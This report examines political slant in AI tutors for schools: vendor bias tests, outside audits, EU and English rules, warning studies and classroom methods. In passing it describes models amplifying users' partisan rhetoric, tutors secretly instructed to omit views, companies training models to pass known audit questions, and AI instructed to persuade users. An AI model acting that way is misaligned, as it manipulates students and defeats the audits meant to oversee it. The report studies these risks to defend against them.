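Anthropic tests a model for even-handedness by giving it pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model must argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. Another model grades the answers. If one side gets three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the score for even-handedness falls. The test also checks how well the model addresses opposing views and how often it refuses to answer.

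The choice of model to mark the answers can affect the score. Anthropic normally uses Claude, but its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 marked 250 of the prompts. The two models' marks differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias.

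OpenAI tests whether slanted or emotional wording in a prompt leads to a biased answer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to neutral to conservative. GPT-5 stayed mostly neutral when the wording was balanced or slightly partisan. When the wording was emotional, it sometimes gave opinions of its own, covered only one side or amplified the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

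This is closer to how students write than a request for two opposing essays. However, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out answers that rely on web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. A student writing about a bill now before parliament would probably need a search, and the systems that select the sources could introduce a slant that the test would miss.

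Neither test would detect homogenization. A tutor that gave every student the same four arguments about taxing the wealthy, two on each side, could get an excellent score on both. The companies also test their own models and products, but a school's tutor may have a different system prompt, a reading list and a memory of each student. A school could try the same prompts on its own tutor, but it would still need to read some of the answers to see which arguments never came up.

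### Audits by outsiders

The American Mind proposes that a think tank, watchdog or government agency ask every widely used school model a standard set of questions once a year. One example is a student's question about how many genders there are. Parents would disagree about the right answer, but they could all read what the tutor wrote. Publishing the full answers would therefore be more useful than a score, which would depend on the auditor's idea of neutrality.

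A fixed list of questions would let parents compare this year's answers with last year's. But a company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, so auditors would have to keep some of them secret. They would also need to test more than once a year, because changing a system prompt takes minutes, and a slant introduced the day after an annual audit could last until the next one.

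Outside auditors usually reach a model through an API, a connection for programmers that bypasses the app's own instructions, tools and memory. The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided this by using a browser extension to send its questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. Schools could adapt the method by having volunteers install a similar extension. The auditors wouldn't need to read any old chats, which would help in Estonia, where the law treats them as private correspondence.

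A new answer can still reveal something the student once told the tutor. Participants in the Princeton audit therefore read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. The researchers also ran a program to remove sensitive information. These precautions and the marking both take time. If 160 students each asked 20 questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, the auditors would have 12,800 answers to mark. They would probably have to use AI judges, which may themselves be slanted.

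Checking real students' accounts offers the best chance of catching a tutor that slants its answers only for certain students. If it did this to 5% of students, a random sample of 160 would include about eight who were affected. But volunteers are not a random sample, and students who have told the tutor the most about themselves have the most reason not to volunteer.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in education. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one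 standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

A tutor already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include tutors for state schools, must comply by August 2030.

Many civics tutors may never be subject to these duties. A system used in education is high-risk if it helps admit students, assess their learning, choose their level of study or detect cheating in exams. In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports when deciding grades, but a pronunciation tool that only gives students feedback is not. By that reasoning, a tutor that explained the causes of a war but had no part in grading would fall outside the education category, however slanted its explanation. These examples could still change, since the Commission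 released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as a draft in May.

Even for a high-risk tutor, the duty to look for bias covers only harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination. A political slant in how a tutor discusses taxes isn't obviously any of these. The Act also treats systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, but a company selling a history tutor would say the tutor is intended to teach history.

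The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. A secret instruction to leave out capital flight is arguably deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm. That would be difficult if most of a slanted lesson's effect faded within weeks.

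England's rules address a tutor's behavior more directly. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, which the department expanded in January 2026. Products should not flatter students, deceive them, express unjustified confidence or use other "manipulative or persuasive strategies". They should remember what a student types only if it is directly relevant to learning or needed for monitoring. This limit on memory could keep a tutor from storing a student's complaints about taxes, and so might reduce political sycophancy even though the standards never mention politics.

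The standards do not require political balance or a test for slant. Schools in England already have a legal duty to avoid promoting partisan views and to present political issues in a balanced way, but each school would have to work out for itself whether its tutor complies. The standards are guidance rather than law, and Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools do not yet meet them.

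Students would lose some privacy under these standards, under which products should record what students type and the replies they get, report how long each student uses the tool, and tell teachers how often students try to get it to do their thinking. Those records could help a school find a slant in the replies, but they could also discourage a student from asking about a religion or a party that the adults around them dislike.

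The US order on federal purchases does cover political slant, but it applies to few schools. A school system could write its own terms into a contract instead. The most useful terms would probably be the right to read the full system prompt, notice before the supplier changes the prompt or the model, and permission for outsiders to audit the tutor and publish what they find. The school and the supplier could accept these without agreeing on what counts as neutral. A supplier might reject them from a single school but accept them from a ministry buying for a whole country. The school could also insist on keeping the old version of the tutor until teachers have tried the new one, though it would then wait longer for corrections.

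### Warning students

A warning costs almost nothing and doesn't require the provider's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested one on 3,208 Americans who were about to talk to an AI instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences saying that AI models are not always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasize one side. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

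The warning reduced the AI's influence on people's views but left much of it in place. One calculation found that the warning cut the shift in views by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In points on a 100-point scale, the reduction was closer to a quarter, because warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points on average, while people who saw no warning moved by 8.4. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very imprecise.

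In the second experiment, telling some participants which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Schools might therefore be able to use one notice for every topic, although students who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. The experiments measured the warning's effect only once, straight after a conversation. Warnings did not protect people from the slanted autocomplete assistant, so a notice may work better against an AI that argues openly than against one that helps write an essay.

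The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests that it did not make them suspicious of everything. But these experiments used AI only to persuade people on questions where both sides have reasonable arguments. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning would also make people resist an AI that was correcting a mistake.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

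Some people first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman, with Donald Trump for Democrats and with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the stronger one. The share of people who gave up the belief completely was 34% without a message and 22% with the stronger one.

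The message led people to write and argue more. They seem to have used the extra effort to defend a mistake, though in another setting it might be a sign of good teaching. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

Suppose a tutor discusses ten questions with a student and moves her view by 2 points each time, nine times towards the truth and once away from it. A warning that halves every shift would prevent 1 point of error but also 9 points of correction. The warning would be worthwhile only if it mainly reduced the misleading shift, or if the tutor were wrong much more often.

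The wording may matter. A milder message mentioned bias that AI companies try to correct, but did not accuse ChatGPT of favouring either party. ChatGPT was significantly more persuasive after this message than after the partisan ones. A school could therefore tell students that any tutor may leave things out, without saying that the tutor is biased against their political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test such a notice in schools, and students will also hear the partisan version from politicians.

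### Asking more than one model

A student could also compare answers from several models. Disagreement between them would show her where to look further, but she might take it as proof that nobody knows the answer. The 20 advisers in the calculation by Sasahara and colleagues split on most questions, even though their majority was almost always right. If she read every split that way, she would often reject a correct majority.

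Close votes should still make her less confident. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Few students would consult 14 models. Suppose a student asks three, each correct 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The table compares three models that make mistakes independently with three that are either all correct or all wrong on 77% of questions, as in the invented case used earlier.

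| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73% of questions | 94% of questions |
| They are right when they all agree | 99.9% | 92% |
| The majority is right when they split | 90% | 90% |

If the models mostly make the same mistakes, she learns little more from their agreement than from one model's answer, even though she sees them agree much more often. A teacher could use the first row as a rough test. Three independent models of this accuracy should disagree on about 27 of every 100 questions. If the three being tested disagree on only six, they probably share many mistakes, unless the questions are unusually easy.

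These figures are calculations, not results from students. In an experiment cited by Sasahara and colleagues, a single dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to follow the other advisers, but wider disagreement confused them. Students would therefore need some practice in handling disagreement between models. Consulting more models also takes longer and may mean giving personal information to more companies. For a factual question, such as how much a tax raised last year, checking the official statistics would usually be better than asking a third chatbot.

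### Letting students choose a perspective

Andrew Hall, who writes Free Systems, proposes that users openly choose a political perspective instead of letting the model guess one from their past chats. He built a simple web app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers versions from named points of view. He also sketched three designs for ordinary chatbots: offering a partisan analysis after the usual answer, showing several perspectives side by side, or having users choose a perspective before they start.

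Letting users choose among political perspectives would make a slant visible and give them some control over it. Somebody would still have to write the perspectives, and a conservative might not recognize the conservative one. Hall suggests asking political groups to write or approve their own, letting outside groups publish them in a marketplace, or basing them on well-known politicians' speeches and writings.

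Students might choose the perspective they already agree with. Hall raises this echo-chamber problem and cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics but learned less from them. In Hall's own work with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats and Republicans each preferred their own side's answers to the other side's, but both liked neutral answers best. Those participants were judging answers that researchers showed them, and a student who wants to finish an essay may choose differently. Hall's app is a prototype, so it doesn't show how people would use it.

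For a class, the side-by-side design seems safest because students can't avoid the other side by never selecting it. It means more reading, and somebody must decide which two views to show. In a lesson on a tax, the obvious pair might be a socialist and a libertarian, which would leave out a farmer who supports the tax but wants an exemption for land. A teacher could let students choose a third perspective after reading the first two.

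### What the class does with the answers

Teachers can reduce the risk without changing the tutor. The simplest way is to have students write down their own views and the questions they want answered before they open the tutor. The experiment with metaphors suggests this would preserve much of the class's variety, though its participants weren't writing about politics.

This disadvantages students who know nothing about the topic. In the trial by Fischer and colleagues, students who could use the tutor from the start learned more than those who first had to read alone. A teacher could keep the first step to five minutes and ask students only for questions, since even a student who has never heard of capital flight can ask who would be worse off.

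England's standards expect tutors to give hints before answers and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. The evidence that this protects learning comes mainly from maths. On a question like the minimum wage, hints could steer students just as slanted questions could. Teachers could reduce this risk by setting tasks with more than one acceptable result, such as writing the best case for each side.

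Students could then compare what the tutor told them. The standards suggest that a tutor remind students to ask a classmate or teacher, but a teacher can make this part of the lesson. If everyone asks the tutor the same assigned question and brings the answer to class, a group of four can see whether one of them got a different account, and nobody has to reveal any other chats. The students can also check whether all four answers left out the same thing, but they may not notice the omission, so the teacher would need at least one source that didn't come from an AI, such as a newspaper report or a local employer willing to answer questions.

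The best evidence for discussion on political topics comes from the deliberative polls, which brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, unlike conversations with AI. But the participants were adults with much more time and support than a school lesson allows. They also came from across the country, while a class from one neighbourhood may have nobody who holds the other view. Even ten minutes of comparison would take up a fifth of a 50-minute lesson.

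When a student has no one to argue against, a tutor can take the opposing side. This is one of the few arrangements here with evidence from students discussing politics. Miller and colleagues found that practising with an AI had benefits, but did not find that it improved students' judgment. Because the tutor may make more mistakes when arguing for one side than for the other, students could check one factual claim from each side before the discussion. This would take more time but give them practice in correcting the tutor.

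England's standards could hinder debate practice with an AI tutor, because a tutor that argues a case well is persuasive by design. The standards allow role-play that is brief, clearly framed and useful for teaching, but only as an exception to the rules against making a product seem human. The department could state that this exception also applies to classroom debate. Otherwise, unsure suppliers might remove the feature, and students would lose a practice opponent.
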